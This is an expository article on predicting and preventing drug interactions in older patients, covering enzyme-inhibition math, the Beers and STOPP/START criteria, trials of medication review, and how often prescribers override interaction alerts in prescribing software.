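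The FDA had worried that doctors would replace benzodiazepines with other sedating drugs, and wrote the opioid warnings to cover those too. Some doctors may have made that switch. University of Michigan's *Long-term opioid prescribing fell, but millions still receive extended opioid therapy* reports that the share of long-term opioid patients who also received a benzodiazepine fell from 43.8% in 2015 to 33.5% in 2023, while the share who received gabapentin or a related drug rose from 47% to 58.7%. Doctors often prescribe gabapentin and related drugs for pain, so they may have been using them to replace opioids rather than benzodiazepines. Either way, many patients moved from one combination in the Beers table to another. By 2019, as RheumNow notes, the FDA was also warning about breathing problems in patients who combine opioids with gabapentin or related drugs.

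### Theophylline and ciprofloxacin

The liver breaks down most theophylline with an enzyme called CYP1A2. The antibiotic ciprofloxacin partly blocks that enzyme, so theophylline builds up from one dose to the next.

Pharmacologists can estimate the size of such an effect with a standard formula:

ratio = 1 / (fm/(1 + I/Ki) + (1 − fm))

- **ratio** is the patient's total exposure to the drug with the inhibitor, divided by the exposure without it. Exposure here means the area under the curve of blood concentration over time.
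- **fm** is the fraction of the drug's removal that normally goes through the blocked enzyme.
- **I** is the concentration of the inhibitor at the enzyme.
- **Ki** is the inhibition constant. The smaller it is, the less inhibitor it takes to slow the enzyme. When I equals Ki, the enzyme removes the drug at half its usual rate.

The denominator is the share of the normal removal rate that remains. Suppose fm is 0.9 and I/Ki is 9. The enzyme's route slows tenfold, from 0.9 to 0.09. The other routes still contribute 0.1, so the body removes the drug at 0.19 of its normal rate. Exposure therefore rises to 1/0.19, or about 5.3 times normal.

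Even an inhibitor that blocked the enzyme completely could not raise the ratio above 1/(1 − fm), which is 10 in this example, because the other routes would still eliminate the drug. If the enzyme handled only 30% of the drug, the original inhibitor would raise exposure by only 37%. The formula assumes that the inhibitor's concentration stays constant, that its effect is reversible, and that the drug's concentration is too low to saturate the enzyme.

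The real interaction is much weaker than the one in the example. In volunteers, ciprofloxacin has typically cut theophylline clearance by around 20–30%, which raises exposure to 1.25–1.43 times its normal level. With fm still at 0.9, an I/Ki of only 0.5 gives the 1.43-fold exposure.

A 43% rise would be harmless with many drugs, but it matters with theophylline because poisoning becomes a concern above about 20 milligrams per liter, and a patient who is stable at 15 would rise to about 21. Theophylline poisoning can cause abnormal heart rhythms and seizures. Researchers in Ontario later studied patients aged 66 and over who took theophylline, and found that those admitted to hospital with theophylline poisoning were nearly twice as likely to have recently taken ciprofloxacin. This pair therefore has both evidence that older patients are harmed and a measured change in blood levels, which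 the opioid studies lack.

The formula is less accurate when pharmacologists reuse its values for another drug. CYP1A2 also breaks down the muscle relaxant tizanidine, and in volunteers ciprofloxacin raised exposure to tizanidine about tenfold. With an I/Ki of 0.5, the formula predicts that exposure will rise to at most 1.5 times its usual level, even for a drug that only CYP1A2 breaks down. Part of the reason for the difference may be that the liver is exposed to a high concentration of ciprofloxacin soon after the patient swallows it. Someone who had studied only theophylline would have correctly predicted that exposure to tizanidine would rise, but would have badly underestimated how much.

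### What companies test before approval

Regulators expect companies to look for interactions of this kind while developing a drug. In 2024 the International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together drug regulators and the industry, adopted a guideline called ICH M12. It asks companies to study both how other drugs may affect a new drug and how the new drug may affect them.

The company first runs laboratory tests on human liver samples or cells to find out which enzymes break the new drug down, and whether the drug blocks those enzymes or makes the body produce more of them. It runs similar tests on transporters, the proteins that carry drugs in and out of cells. For reversible inhibition, the company can usually rule out a problem if the drug's highest unbound concentration in the blood is below 2% of Ki. By the formula, such a drug would raise exposure to the other drug by at most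 2%.

If the laboratory results don't rule out an interaction, the company can refine its prediction with a computer model or test the drug in people, usually healthy volunteers. When an enzyme accounts for at least a quarter of the new drug's removal from the body, the volunteers generally take the drug with and without a strong inhibitor of that enzyme. To test whether the new drug itself affects an enzyme, they take a well-understood drug that depends on that enzyme, such as caffeine for CYP1A2, with and without the new one. The new drug counts as a strong inhibitor if it raises exposure to a sensitive test drug at least fivefold, a moderate one if at least twofold, and a weak one if at least 1.25-fold.

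M12 deals with pharmacokinetic interactions, in which one drug changes the other's concentration. A new sedative could pass every test in M12 and still be dangerous with an opioid, because the combination can cause harm without such a change.

### Why one rule can cover many drugs

A company can't test its drug against every other drug on the market, but it doesn't need to if it knows the mechanism of an interaction. If a strong inhibitor of an enzyme raises exposure to a new drug sixfold, other strong inhibitors of the same enzyme will probably have a similar effect, and the label can warn about all of them. M12's standard test drugs are meant to let companies generalize from one result in this way.

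Pharmacologists can apply the same reasoning to drugs that act on the same receptor. All the studies behind the 2016 warning concerned opioid painkillers, but the FDA extended the warning to opioid cough medicines because they act the same way. The agency's labeling guidance allows a warning for a whole class of drugs even when there are data on only some of them.

However, a rule about a whole drug class treats its drugs alike, even if their risks differ. Among the veterans, temazepam was associated with a 37% lower risk of fatal overdose than clonazepam, another benzodiazepine, possibly because different patients received the two drugs.

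To predict an interaction, drugs have to be grouped by the enzyme they block rather than by chemical resemblance. Ciprofloxacin and levofloxacin are both fluoroquinolones, but levofloxacin has little effect on theophylline, and the Ontario researchers found no increase in poisoning with it. The Beers entry therefore names ciprofloxacin rather than the whole family. Similarly, two AI agent tools from the same supplier may have little in common, while an email tool and a tool that requests web pages can both send private data to a stranger.

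### Three drugs or more

Ten drugs taken by one patient can form 45 pairs and 968 combinations of three or more, including 120 trios. Across 1,000 drugs there are about 166 million trios. Studies before approval usually test a new drug with one other drug, so most larger combinations have never been studied together and are unlikely to be.

Many patients take drug combinations known to be risky. AJMC (2026) reports that 72.3% of long-term opioid patients in 2023 also received a benzodiazepine, gabapentin or a related drug, or a stimulant. The separate shares for the three types add up to 98.9%, so some patients must have received more than one type. The figures imply that between 20% and 27% of long-term opioid patients received at least two of the three types in addition to their opioid, though not necessarily on the same days.

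Blocking two of a drug's routes out of the body can do far more than either block alone would suggest. Take an invented drug that the body removes by three routes, which handle 85%, 10% and 5% of it:

| Routes blocked | Removal left | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| The 85% route | 15% | 6.7 times normal |
| The 10% route | 90% | 1.1 times normal |
| Both | 5% | 20 times normal |

The second inhibitor looks trivial by itself, but in a patient already taking the first it triples the exposure.

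Researchers gave volunteers repaglinide, a diabetes drug, with each of two other drugs and then with both. Gemfibrozil, which lowers blood fats, raised repaglinide exposure about 8-fold, while the antifungal itraconazole raised it only 1.4-fold. Together they raised it about 19-fold, well above the 11-fold increase that multiplying the two effects would predict. The researchers knew the enzymes involved and had a reason to test all three drugs together. No comparable formula exists for the combined effect of drugs that act on the brain, so the Beers panel counts them instead.

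### Older patients and rare harms

The healthy volunteers in interaction studies are mostly young or middle-aged, with good kidneys and few other medicines. The large studies of patient records don't always make up for this. Sun and colleagues left out everyone over 64 at the start, and although Hernandez and colleagues used Medicare data, many of their patients were younger people with disabilities.

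In 1999, a large trial found that adding the heart drug spironolactone to standard treatment, usually including an ACE inhibitor, saved lives in severe heart failure. Both drugs can raise potassium, but dangerously high levels were uncommon in the trial because its investigators excluded people with poor kidney function and checked potassium often. Doctors in Ontario then began prescribing the pair widely to patients aged 66 and over, many of whom would not have qualified for the trial. Among Ontario heart failure patients of that age taking ACE inhibitors, hospital admissions for high potassium rose from 2.4 per 1,000 in 1994 to 11 per 1,000 in 2001.

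Drug trials can miss rare harms because they include too few people. If 3,000 people take a drug in trials and none has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. Interactions are harder to rule out because fewer people take both drugs. If only 100 of the 3,000 also took the second drug, the rate among people on both could be as high as 3%.

Bayer withdrew its cholesterol drug cerivastatin in 2001, about four years after it came on the market. By then the FDA had reports of 31 Americans who had died of severe muscle breakdown while taking it, and 12 of them had also been taking gemfibrozil. The following year, researchers gave the two drugs to volunteers and found that gemfibrozil raised exposure to cerivastatin more than fivefold.

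## Whether the drug lists predict and prevent harm

A list can contain only dangerous combinations, such as gemfibrozil with cerivastatin, and still miss most of the patients whom drugs injure, or flag them without helping them. Researchers therefore test prediction and prevention separately. To test prediction, they check whether the listed drugs cause much of the harm and whether patients who take them suffer more harm. To test prevention, they give a list's advice to some doctors and not to others, then count the injuries among each group's patients.

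### STOPP and START

Much of this research uses STOPP/START, a pair of European lists that a team at University College Cork first published in 2008. STOPP lists drugs to stop. START, which has no counterpart in the Beers Criteria, lists drugs that a patient's condition calls for but that doctors often fail to prescribe, such as an ACE inhibitor for a patient with heart failure or coronary artery disease.

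Many STOPP criteria depend on why the patient takes a drug or how long they have taken it. A full dose of an acid-reducing drug is fine for an uncomplicated ulcer, but only for up to eight weeks. To apply that rule, a program needs the diagnosis and the start date as well as the prescription.

*STOPP/START criteria for potentially inappropriate prescribing in older people* (O'Mahony, Cherubini and colleagues, 2023) presents the third version, with 133 STOPP and 57 START criteria, up from 65 and 22 in the first. Eleven physicians from eight European countries voted on the criteria in a Delphi process, much as the Beers panel does. O'Mahony and colleagues concede that 190 criteria are a lot to work through in an ordinary medication review and that doctors will need software.

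### How much harm comes from listed drugs

Budnitz, Lovegrove and colleagues (2011) estimated in *Emergency Hospitalizations for Adverse Drug Events in Older Americans* that adverse drug events caused about 100,000 emergency hospitalizations a year among people aged 65 and over. They based the estimate on 5,077 cases between 2007 and 2009 from 58 hospitals chosen to represent the United States.

Drugs on the 2003 Beers list were involved in 6.6% of these hospitalizations. More than half of those cases involved digoxin, a heart drug that the list allowed at low doses or for certain rhythm problems. Excluding digoxin, the share was 3.2%. Warfarin was involved in 33.3% of the hospitalizations. Warfarin, insulin, diabetes pills and antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin together accounted for 67%.

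Some of this is simply because so many people take warfarin. Budnitz and colleagues therefore also calculated the number of hospitalizations for every 10,000 outpatient visits at which a doctor ordered or continued the drug:

| Drug | Share of hospitalizations | Hospitalizations per 10,000 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | 33.3% | 20.0 |
| Insulin | 13.9% | 19.1 |
| Digoxin | 3.5% | 5.0 |
| All Beers drugs | 6.6% | 1.1 |
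| Beers drugs without digoxin | 3.2% | 0.6 |

Visits are only a rough measure of how many people take a drug and for how long, but this imprecision is unlikely to explain a difference of 17-fold or more.

An earlier 2007 study by Budnitz and others found a similar pattern in emergency visits from 2004 and 2005. Drugs that older people should always avoid, according to the Beers list, caused 3.6% of the visits for adverse drug events, while warfarin, insulin and digoxin caused 33.3%. The share for the whole Beers list, including drugs that are inappropriate only in some circumstances, was 8.8%, according to MDedge. After the researchers adjusted for how often doctors prescribed each drug, the risk of an emergency visit was 35 times greater with the three drugs than with the "always avoid" group, according to Hospital Pharmacy Europe. In 2013 and 2014, drugs on the 2015 Beers list were linked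 to 3.4% of older people's emergency visits for drug harm in data from the same surveillance system.

These shares roughly measure sensitivity, and they are far below the 58.3% that the Beers Criteria scored in the primary care study, where the standard was an expert review of prescriptions. The gap is mostly due to different definitions. An expert reviewer judges whether a drug was a poor choice, and warfarin often isn't, because it prevents strokes even though some people who take it bleed.

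The hospital figures probably undercount harm from listed drugs. Eric Widera objected on GeriPal, a geriatrics blog, that Budnitz and colleagues counted an event only if an emergency doctor recognized it and wrote it down. Emergency doctors are very good at spotting a hemorrhage in someone on warfarin, but probably much worse at spotting delirium caused by an antihistamine, which another doctor may diagnose days later, if anyone does. Budnitz and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They also left out the part of the Beers list that applies only to patients with particular diseases. Even so, listed drugs would have to cause several times as many hospitalizations as the records show to match warfarin.

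The Beers list has changed since then. The 2023 edition advises against starting warfarin as a first choice for its most common uses, and it warns about all sulfonylureas, which are among the diabetes pills in the hospital data. A repeat of the study with that edition would probably find a larger share of harm from listed drugs, but the longer list would not by itself have made patients safer.

STOPP deliberately omits the most obvious dangers, such as bleeding from warfarin-type drugs and low blood sugar from insulin. Hamilton, Gallagher and colleagues (2011) explain in *Potentially Inappropriate Medications Defined by STOPP Criteria and the Risk of Adverse Drug Events* that STOPP covers common, avoidable prescribing mistakes, and that a list of everything that could go wrong would be too unwieldy to use. That is reasonable, but it means that a doctor who has dealt with every flag on a patient's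 chart may have left the largest risks unaddressed, since managing those takes blood tests and dose changes.

In the American records, doctors implicated two drugs in 17.6% of the hospitalizations. Among warfarin cases, they did so in 12.5%, and the second drug was most often an antiplatelet. The true share of hospitalizations caused by drug combinations is probably higher, because the surveillance system recorded at most two drugs per case, and a doctor treating a broken hip may not consider that three sedating drugs caused the fall.

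### Whether flagged patients come to more harm

Budnitz and colleagues started with injuries and worked back to the drugs. Hamilton and colleagues instead started with 600 consecutive patients aged 65 and over who arrived at a university hospital in Cork with an acute illness. They applied both lists to every patient and looked at who had been harmed. Two physicians and two pharmacists reviewed each suspected adverse drug event, and at least three of the four had to agree on whether it had contributed to the admission.

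The panel found 329 adverse drug events in 158 patients. It judged that 151 of these events had helped cause the admission and were definitely or possibly avoidable. STOPP listed the drug problem behind 94 of those (62%), and the 2003 Beers Criteria listed 34 (23%). Both lists covered most falls in patients on benzodiazepines. Only STOPP covered the ten falls in patients on opioids, and neither covered the ten cases of low sodium from diuretics.

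After adjusting for age, illness, number of drugs and other differences, Hamilton and colleagues calculated that each STOPP drug raised the odds of an adverse event by a factor of 1.85 (95% confidence interval 1.51 to 2.26). For Beers drugs the factor was 1.28 (0.95 to 1.72), an interval that includes 1, so the data were also compatible with no effect. They concluded that STOPP, unlike Beers, predicts avoidable harm.

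The study's own counts suggest a smaller difference. STOPP flagged 610 prescriptions, 2.6 times as many as Beers (235), and matched 170 of the 329 adverse events, 2.5 times as many as Beers (67). Both lists matched about 28 events per 100 flags, though this is a rough figure because one event can involve two listed drugs. STOPP matched more events mainly because it flagged more prescriptions, and its flags were no more likely to match an adverse event.

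The panel was not independent of STOPP either, because all four members had helped to create the list. They did not apply it while judging which harms were avoidable, but their views on that question had presumably shaped what they put on it. The 2003 Beers list was also at a disadvantage in Ireland because it included several drugs no longer sold in most of Europe.

*Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing and Potential Prescribing Omissions* (Brannigan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) later tested newer versions of both lists, using data from the ADAPT cohort of patients at another Irish hospital, in Dublin. In 2016 and 2017, the cohort's researchers screened 3,091 people aged 65 and over as they were admitted, and identified 361 whose admission was caused at least partly by an adverse drug reaction (a harmful and unintended response to a drug). For comparison, they randomly selected 437 patients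 admitted for other reasons.

Neither list separated the two groups reliably:

| List | Patients flagged | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Beers 2019 | 90% | 1.66 (1.00 to 2.77) |
| STOPP version 2 | 70% | 1.07 (0.79 to 1.45) |
| START version 2 | 83% | 0.72 (0.50 to 1.06) |

This time Beers had the higher estimate, but that doesn't show it is the better list, because the hospital's data allowed Brannigan and colleagues to apply only 48 of the 80 STOPP criteria. The interval for Beers is also very wide, in part because only 83 of the 798 patients had no Beers flag. It runs from no effect to nearly triple the odds, so the study doesn't prove that listed drugs are harmless.

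A list that flags nine in ten patients can't do much to sort them by risk. Most of the Beers flags came from the "use with caution" category, which includes diuretics (taken by 56% of the patients) and aspirin (53%). The people in the comparison group were ill enough to be in hospital, and many took ten or more drugs. The lists might be better at distinguishing these patients from healthier people at home, but doctors have little need for a list to do that.

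Some individual criteria predicted harm much better than the lists as a whole. One STOPP criterion covers patients with stable arterial disease who take both an antiplatelet drug and an anticoagulant. These patients had almost three times the odds of an admission caused by a drug reaction, with a confidence interval from 1.81 to 4.85. The estimate doesn't adjust for age or other illnesses, but it fits the pharmacology, since both drugs make bleeding more likely. A short list of such combinations might predict harm better than the full list, which includes many weaker criteria.

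Results from other countries vary widely. Hamilton and colleagues cite two large studies that found no significant link between Beers drugs and adverse events. They also cite a Brazilian study that found 2.3 times the risk and a study of 550 outpatients in Taiwan that found more than 15 times the risk. A later Taiwanese study, *Using PIM-Taiwan, PRISCUS, and Beers criteria to assess potentially inappropriate medication use*, found that Beers predicted which patients would return to hospital within 90 days better than the other two lists did, although people return for many reasons besides their medicines.

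Japanese data come closer to giving a positive predictive value. In *Evaluation of the Direct Costs of Managing Adverse Drug Events*, 17 of 519 outpatients (3.3%) and 23 of 481 inpatients (4.8%) taking drugs on a Japanese version of the Beers list had an adverse drug event, so nearly all the flagged patients were unharmed at the time.

### Giving doctors the advice

Researchers need randomized trials, not prediction studies, to show what happens when a doctor stops a listed drug. There are few such trials. *Assessing Potentially Inappropriate Medications in Seniors* counts five that used STOPP with hospital patients aged 65 and over.

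The SENATOR trial tested software in six European teaching hospitals between 2016 and 2018, with patients who were at least 65 and had three or more chronic conditions. The protocol, *The effect of SENATOR*, describes how the software checked each patient's medicines against STOPP and START, looked for interactions, and suggested ways to prevent delirium without drugs. The researchers placed the software's report in the patient's medical record and asked a senior doctor to consider it. The control group received the hospital's usual care.

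Doctors followed only about 15% of the STOPP and START advice. The software did not reduce adverse drug reactions, which affected about a quarter of the patients in each group. Because doctors followed so little of the advice, the trial provides almost no evidence about whether the advice was good. It does show that putting a computer's report in a patient's file is a poor way to change prescriptions.

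*Optimizing Therapy to Prevent Avoidable Hospital Admissions in Multimorbid Older Adults (OPERAM)* (Blum, Sallevelt and colleagues, 2021) reports a more serious attempt, a trial with 2,008 hospital patients in Switzerland, the Netherlands, Belgium and Ireland. All were at least 70, had three or more chronic conditions and took five or more long-term drugs. For patients in the intervention group, a doctor and a pharmacist reviewed the medicines together, using software based on STOPP/START. The researchers randomized groups of hospital doctors so that no doctor would treat some patients with the resulting advice and others without it.

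About 62% of the patients to whom the criteria applied had at least one recommendation carried out. Inappropriate prescribing fell, but hospital admissions caused by drugs did not. The rate of first falls was 0.96 times the rate under usual care (confidence interval 0.79 to 1.15), and the death rate was 0.90 times the rate under usual care (0.71 to 1.13). The result for deaths is therefore consistent with anything from a 29% reduction to a 13% increase.

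O'Mahony and colleagues, several of whom worked on these trials, blame the results largely on how few recommendations doctors followed. They point to an earlier trial at a single hospital, where a physician applied the first version of STOPP/START by hand and explained the advice to the attending doctors face to face. Those doctors followed 81% of the STOPP recommendations and 87% of the START ones. During their hospital stay, 11.7% of their patients had adverse drug reactions, compared with 21.0% of patients under usual care.

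This is the best evidence that the lists can prevent harm, and it fits the explanation that uptake matters. But it comes from one hospital and from the group that wrote the lists. The trial also can't separate the effect of the criteria from the effect of having a trained colleague review each patient's medicines. That colleague might have noticed many of the same problems without a list.

### Success at stopping drugs

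Trials look more successful when they count prescriptions. D-PRESCRIBE, a trial published in 2018, tested whether community pharmacists in Quebec could get older people to stop taking any of four types of listed drug: sleeping pills and other sedatives, older antihistamines, the diabetes drug glyburide, and painkillers like ibuprofen. The pharmacists gave patients a brochure about the risks and alternatives, and sent their doctors a written recommendation with the evidence. After six months, 43% of these patients had stopped the drug, compared with 12% of those receiving usual care.

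That is a large effect from a cheap intervention. It probably helped that the pharmacists approached patients as well as doctors, because patients could then raise the subject at their next appointment. But the trial's main outcome was whether patients had stopped the drug, and with 489 participants it was too small to show whether they fell less often or spent less time in hospital.

Reviews of the research show the same pattern. O'Mahony and colleagues cite a review of 18 software-based interventions, which clearly improved prescribing but had an uncertain effect on patients' health. Aro and colleagues took a similar view in 2026. *Adverse drug reactions in older adults* is a little more encouraging. It reports fewer drug reactions in 8 of the 15 study arms it counted, but also notes that prescribing software has rarely improved patients' outcomes.

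### Why better prescriptions may not show up as fewer injuries

As an invented example, suppose 20% of patients suffer an adverse drug event within a year, and listed drugs cause 30% of those events. If doctors stopped every listed drug and the replacements were harmless, the rate would fall from 20% to 14%. A trial of about 1,200 patients would have an 80% chance of detecting that drop.

If doctors act on only half the flags, and the replacements cause a third as much harm as the drugs they replace, the changes remove three percentage points of harm and add one back, so the rate falls only to 18%. Detecting that would take about 12,000 patients, six times as many as OPERAM had, and more if the researchers randomized groups of doctors. OPERAM's result is what one would expect if the lists did no good, or if they did a modest amount of good that a trial of its size would usually miss.

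Nobili and colleagues write that doctors may not act on a flag because they lack time, have limited knowledge of pharmacology or fear stopping a drug that somebody else prescribed. *Polypharmacy Management in the Older Adults* adds that many health professionals don't know the lists exist or find them hard to use.

However, the doctor may often be right to disagree. In a later analysis of OPERAM that O'Mahony and colleagues cite, reviewers considered more than half of the software's STOPP and START recommendations clinically irrelevant to the patient. A criterion that is right on average can still be wrong for many individuals. If a sedative causes falls in ten of every hundred people who take it, advising all hundred to stop may be good policy, but ninety of them would not have fallen because of it, and some will sleep badly without it. Even with the list, a doctor can't tell in advance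 who the ten are.

Part of the problem is that the evidence behind the criteria comes mostly from trials of one disease at a time. Nobili and colleagues give the example of a 79-year-old woman with high blood pressure, diabetes, lung disease, arthritis and osteoporosis. If her doctor followed the guideline for each disease, she would take 12 drugs in 19 daily doses. START could make this worse, because each drug it recommends adding may be sound for one disease, but nobody knows how that drug will affect someone who already takes 11 others.

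O'Mahony and colleagues argue that a trained doctor or pharmacist should interpret the flags and discuss them with the doctor in charge. The single-hospital trial suggests that this works. But an expert then has to look at each patient, which removes much of the advantage of an explicit list.

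## Interaction alerts in prescribing software

Most doctors are warned about risky drug combinations by an on-screen alert as they write a prescription, not by a colleague who reviews each patient's drug list with them. The rules behind these alerts come largely from commercial databases, which list far more combinations than the 12 in the Beers table. Prescribers dismiss about four in five of the alerts.

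### From prescription to alert

Suppose the 74-year-old woman's family doctor orders lorazepam, a benzodiazepine. The software converts the brand or generic name into a standard code for the ingredient and looks up the ingredient's drug classes. It does the same for every drug on her active medication list, then checks each pairing against a table of rules. If her list includes the opioid oxycodone, a rule about opioids and benzodiazepines applies. But if the pain specialist uses a different system and nobody has added the oxycodone to her list, the software finds no match. A pharmacist may then be the first person able to see both drugs. The pharmacist's own software runs a similar check before the lorazepam is dispensed.

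Each rule has a severity level, which determines how hard the warning is to ignore. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes a system with about 5,000 rules at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. For a life-threatening interaction, the doctor had to stop one of the drugs before continuing. For an interaction likely to cause serious injury, the doctor had to either cancel the order or give a reason for overriding the alert, such as "will monitor as recommended". For milder interactions, the software showed a notice without interrupting the doctor.

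### What the record leaves out

Knowing which two drugs a patient takes is often not enough to tell whether the patient is in danger. The Swedish interaction database Janusmed includes a warning that regularly taking more than 2 grams of paracetamol (acetaminophen) a day may increase bleeding in people on warfarin. A program that checks only drug names can't distinguish a patient who takes one tablet for a headache from one who takes eight a day.

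A missing or vague diagnosis causes both unnecessary alerts and missed ones. *Evaluation of Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Sedative-Hypnotic Prescribing in Older Adults* examines an alert at Cedars-Sinai, a health system in California, that appeared when a doctor ordered a sedative for anyone aged 65 or over. Doctors complained in their comments that it also appeared when they ordered the antihistamine diphenhydramine for an allergic reaction. The designers had switched the alert off for patients with a recorded diagnosis of anxiety, but the Beers exception covers only severe generalized anxiety disorder. The alert would therefore not have appeared for many patients whose prescriptions the Beers panel wanted doctors to reconsider, quite possibly including the 74-year-old woman.

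Kidney function is hard to use in alerts even when the record contains a measurement, because a single reading can be misleading. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that doctors overrode 78.2% of alerts based on kidney function. Reviewers judged 29.4% of a sample of those overrides appropriate, and in most of these the patient's reading had dropped temporarily or was fluctuating. If there is no reading, the designers have to choose between warning about every patient and warning about none.

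### How many older people take flagged combinations

A September 2026 *JAMA* study led by Dima Qato of the University of Southern California used a national survey of nearly 5,000 Americans aged 62 to 85 living at home. In 2021–2023, 22.3% of them were taking a drug combination with a potentially major interaction, down from 25.7% in 2015–2016 (Millman, 2026, *Older Americans Are Taking More Medications*). These combinations most often involved antidepressants, statins or antiplatelet drugs.

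The decline is a little surprising because the share of people taking five or more prescription drugs rose from 31% to 35.7% over the same period. Doctors may have become better at avoiding risky pairs, or some of the drugs involved may have gone out of use. The survey can't show whether alerts contributed to the decline, and it counted combinations rather than injuries.

FOX 10 Phoenix's *Older adults taking 5 or more prescription drugs face higher risk* describes another study, in which staff inspected older people's pill bottles. The study found that 11.4% took combinations known to cause major interactions, about half the *JAMA* figure. The two studies may have covered different kinds of people, and such estimates also depend heavily on which interactions researchers count as major.

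### Databases that disagree

*Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* compares three databases used in Switzerland. Together they contained 2,496 interactions involving six anticoagulants. Of these, 13.2% were in all three databases and 63.8% were in only one.

Databases that include the same pair may still disagree about how much it matters. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* gives the ratings of 107 interactions in three databases:

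| Database | Rated major | Advice to avoid or substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Micromedex | 65 (61%) | 25 (23%) |
| Drugs.com | 24 (22%) | 14 (13%) |
| Lexicomp | 17 (16%) | 16 (15%) |

Micromedex rated nearly four times as many pairs major as Lexicomp, but advised against only about one and a half times as many. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what "major" means, not what the doctor should do. The totals in the last column are similar, but the databases could still disagree about which pairs to avoid.

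A commercial database can flag far more patients than the Beers Criteria. *Assessment of the potential of drug-drug interactions among population-based oldest-old people* (Özaydın and Özaydın, 2025) checked the medicines of 549 people in Turkey aged 85 or over. Lexicomp, a commercial database, flagged 300 of the people (54.6%), while the 2019 Beers Criteria flagged eight (1.4%). Agreement between the two was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.024 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

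Comparing all of Lexicomp's flags with the Beers table exaggerates the disagreement, because most of Lexicomp's flags only advised monitoring, whereas the Beers table lists combinations to avoid. Lexicomp's "avoid" rating applied to 21 people, and Beers flagged eight. The two sources still used different criteria, and none of the eight combinations flagged by Beers had Lexicomp's "avoid" rating. Five of the eight people were taking three or more drugs that act on the central nervous system. Lexicomp checks drugs two at a time, so it had no equivalent rule and gave those combinations a "monitor" rating. The other three people were taking two drugs that block acetylcholine, and one of those pairs, the antidepressant paroxetine with the bladder drug solifenacin, wasn't in Lexicomp at all.

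Özaydın and Özaydın conclude that using more than one guide is safer. Extra guides would catch more combinations, but they would also send more warnings to doctors who already dismiss most of the ones they get.

### How often doctors override alerts

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of interaction alerts and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts. The rate in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

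In 2019, doctors at Cedars-Sinai followed even fewer of the alerts about sedatives for older patients: 1% of 14,534 in outpatient clinics and 3% of 4,834 in hospital. One hospital prescriber overrode the alert 914 times that year. Doctors may have heeded somewhat more alerts than these figures show, since the researchers couldn't see whether a doctor changed the order after closing the warning. In many of the comments, doctors explained that the patient already took the drug at home or needed it for short-lived anxiety, such as during a long scan.

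Doctors are sometimes right to override an alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overrides, and in many of them experts had judged whether the doctor was right. For interaction alerts, the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 0% to 95%. For alerts about older patients, the share was 57% in one intensive care study and 14.3% in another. In a study of outpatients, doctors overrode 79% of suggestions based on age, and reviewers agreed with 39% of those overrides.

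Ranges this wide reflect the reviewers' standards as much as the doctors' decisions. Each research team wrote its own criteria, and the close agreement among reviewers within a team (kappa between 0.79 and 0.97) shows only that they applied those criteria consistently. Slight and colleagues judged 68.2% of interaction alert overrides appropriate. Another study in the review covered outpatients over the same three years and reported almost exactly the same override rate, about 60%, but judged only 12% of overrides appropriate. The two teams may well have sampled the same pool of alerts.

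The 68.2% figure may also not apply to doctors in general, because Slight and colleagues sampled 496 overrides from the 62 doctors who overrode most often. Reviewers then searched the patients' charts to see whether the doctors had done what their reasons for overriding implied. Doctors had promised to monitor the patient in 121 of the appropriate overrides, but did so in only 43. Altogether, 214 of the 496 overrides (43%) were both appropriate and followed by the action the doctor's reason implied. Only two doctors' overrides gave "no reasonable alternatives" as the sole reason, although physicians give that explanation in interviews for combining opioids with benzodiazepines. Most of the overridden alerts concerned other drugs, such as statins, for which substitutes are easier to find.

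Researchers often blame overrides on alert fatigue, in which people see so many warnings that they dismiss important ones along with trivial ones. The kidney alerts fit this explanation, since prescribers who triggered more than 20 of them overrode 90.5%, compared with 70% for those who triggered fewer. But a doctor with many kidney patients may also know more about which warnings to ignore, and O'Sullivan and colleagues found no consistent measure of fatigue across studies.

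There is little evidence that interaction alerts prevent much harm. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found only eight suitable studies that compared care with and without the alerts, covering 43,413 patients. The alerts roughly doubled the odds that prescribers would change what they did. The odds of the harmful interactions that the alerts were meant to prevent were 0.86 times those without alerts, with a confidence interval from 0.56 to 1.34, which is consistent with either a worthwhile benefit or an increase in harm.

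### A short list of high-priority interactions

If doctors ignore warnings because there are too many, one remedy is to show only the most serious. In 2012, a panel working for the US government office that oversees health information technology tried to agree on interactions that every electronic health record should flag. The panel included database companies, health record software makers, hospitals and government agencies. It started with 31 candidates and agreed on 15, including an SSRI antidepressant with an MAO inhibitor, an older type of antidepressant. Patients should never take any of these combinations. For many other interactions, the danger depends on the patient or the timing of the doses, which makes a universal rule much harder to write. Experts also drew up a list of interactions that don't justify interrupting a doctor.

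Databases seem to agree more about the most dangerous pairs. *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank* compares a reference set of high-severity interactions with Multum, a commercial database. Multum included 91% of them and rated nearly all of those as major. But a list of the most dangerous pairs might not catch most of the problems in an ordinary clinic.

Tukukino, Parodi López and colleagues (2022), in *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, provide data for estimating what a shorter list would miss. Two physicians reviewed 405 Janusmed alerts for 274 Swedish patients with a median age of 75, and decided whether each alert called for anything more to be done. They found that 35 did (9%). Janusmed sorts its alerts into three categories, so it is possible to work out what would have happened if doctors had seen only some of them:

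| Alerts shown | Number of alerts | Needing action | Share of alerts needing action | Share of the 35 problems caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three categories | 405 | 35 | 9% | 100% |
| Without "uncertain or variable relevance" | 206 | 35 | 17% | 100% |
| Only "avoid the combination" | 9 | 4 | 44% | 11% |

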